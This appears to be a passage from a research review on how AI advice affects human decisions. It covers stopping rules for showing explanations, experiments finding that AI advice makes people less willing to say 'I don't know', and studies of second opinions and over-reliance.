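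Li and colleagues found that people who used this system were significantly more accurate and over-relied less than people who were shown the analyses in other ways, even though they saw fewer of them. The system chose both which analyses to show and when to stop, so the comparison doesn't show how much each choice helped. The system stops when it has no more useful way to steer the person towards the decision it estimates is best, whether or not they understand the case. If that estimate is wrong, it will steer them towards a mistake and then stop.

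### Stopping without an answer

A person may reach the end of a sequence and still not know. In some jobs they can then say so, order a test or ask a colleague. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and no answer is worth 0. Someone who believes an answer with probability p should give it only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is 50% if a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, and 90% if it loses nine times as much.

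AI advice seems to make people less likely to decline to answer a question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

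| Experiment | Money at stake | Said "I don't know" without AI | Said "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments people chose whether to ask for the AI's answer, and in the last one it appeared automatically. The result was much the same, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

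Putting money at stake helped a little. When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often in experiments 2 and 3, and those with AI were right more often in all three experiments that included stakes. But people with AI still lost far more money than people without it. In the last experiment, the average loss works out to about 6.5 cents per question with AI and 0.7 cents without it.

By the threshold above, these people should have declined whenever they thought the AI's answer was less than 50% likely to be right. They probably thought it was much more likely to be right, since nobody had told them that the questions were chosen to make the AI fail. Some of them were therefore acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that they haven't tested advice that is usually correct. With a reliable model, fewer people saying "I don't know" could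 be an improvement.

The way the option appears may also matter. People in this experiment had to type that they didn't know or leave the answer blank. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, "do more research" was one of two choices for every claim, and people picked it for about 60% or more of the wrong verdicts. They also had documents to read, and the system stated how certain it was, so the visible choice may not explain the difference. But a visible choice would be easy to provide and test.

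### Has anyone tested the rules against each other?

Most experiments use one stopping rule for everybody, and very few randomly assign people to different rules. In Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment, the system cut conversations off after ten minutes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes. Using the same limits for everybody makes the groups in an experiment comparable, but researchers can't tell from the results whether a different limit would have been better. Khan and colleagues did vary the number of rounds, but only with AI judges.

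Li and colleagues came closest to testing this in their first experiment, before they built their system. They randomly assigned 284 people to see no analyses, all of them at once, or one at a time. People who saw them one at a time had to view a minimum number and could then stop. Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance did not differ significantly between the three groups on either task. Each group had only 40 to 61 people per task, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

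The minimum was set at random for each case, between one and three. People look at more analyses when a case is hard, but the random minimum had nothing to do with difficulty, so any difference in accuracy between cases with a minimum of one and cases with a minimum of three should come from the extra analyses. For example, if people viewed 1.5 more analyses on average when the minimum was three, and were right 3 percentage points more often, each extra analysis would raise accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their data should allow it.

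In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied who should decide whether people see more advice. With an AI's help, participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In two experiments, some always saw a second opinion, supposedly from another person or another AI. These participants mostly accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and were no more accurate overall.

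In a third experiment, with 336 people, the second opinion appeared only on request. Fewer than two in five people with this option ever used it. Those who did asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, though the difference could be due to chance (p = .086). Among 31 people who asked for opinions that usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. Under-reliance was not significantly higher.

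This result is promising for letting people decide, but the evidence is weak. People who ask for a second opinion may already be more careful, and Lu and colleagues could match them to others only on characteristics such as age, education and scores on a short reasoning test. They also ran the two arrangements in separate experiments, so nobody was randomly assigned to one or the other.

A direct test of stopping rules would give everyone the same questions and the same pool of explanations, and randomly assign only the rule. It would also need comparison groups that see a fixed number of explanations, equal to the average number seen under each rule. Otherwise a rule could seem better just because people read more explanations under it.
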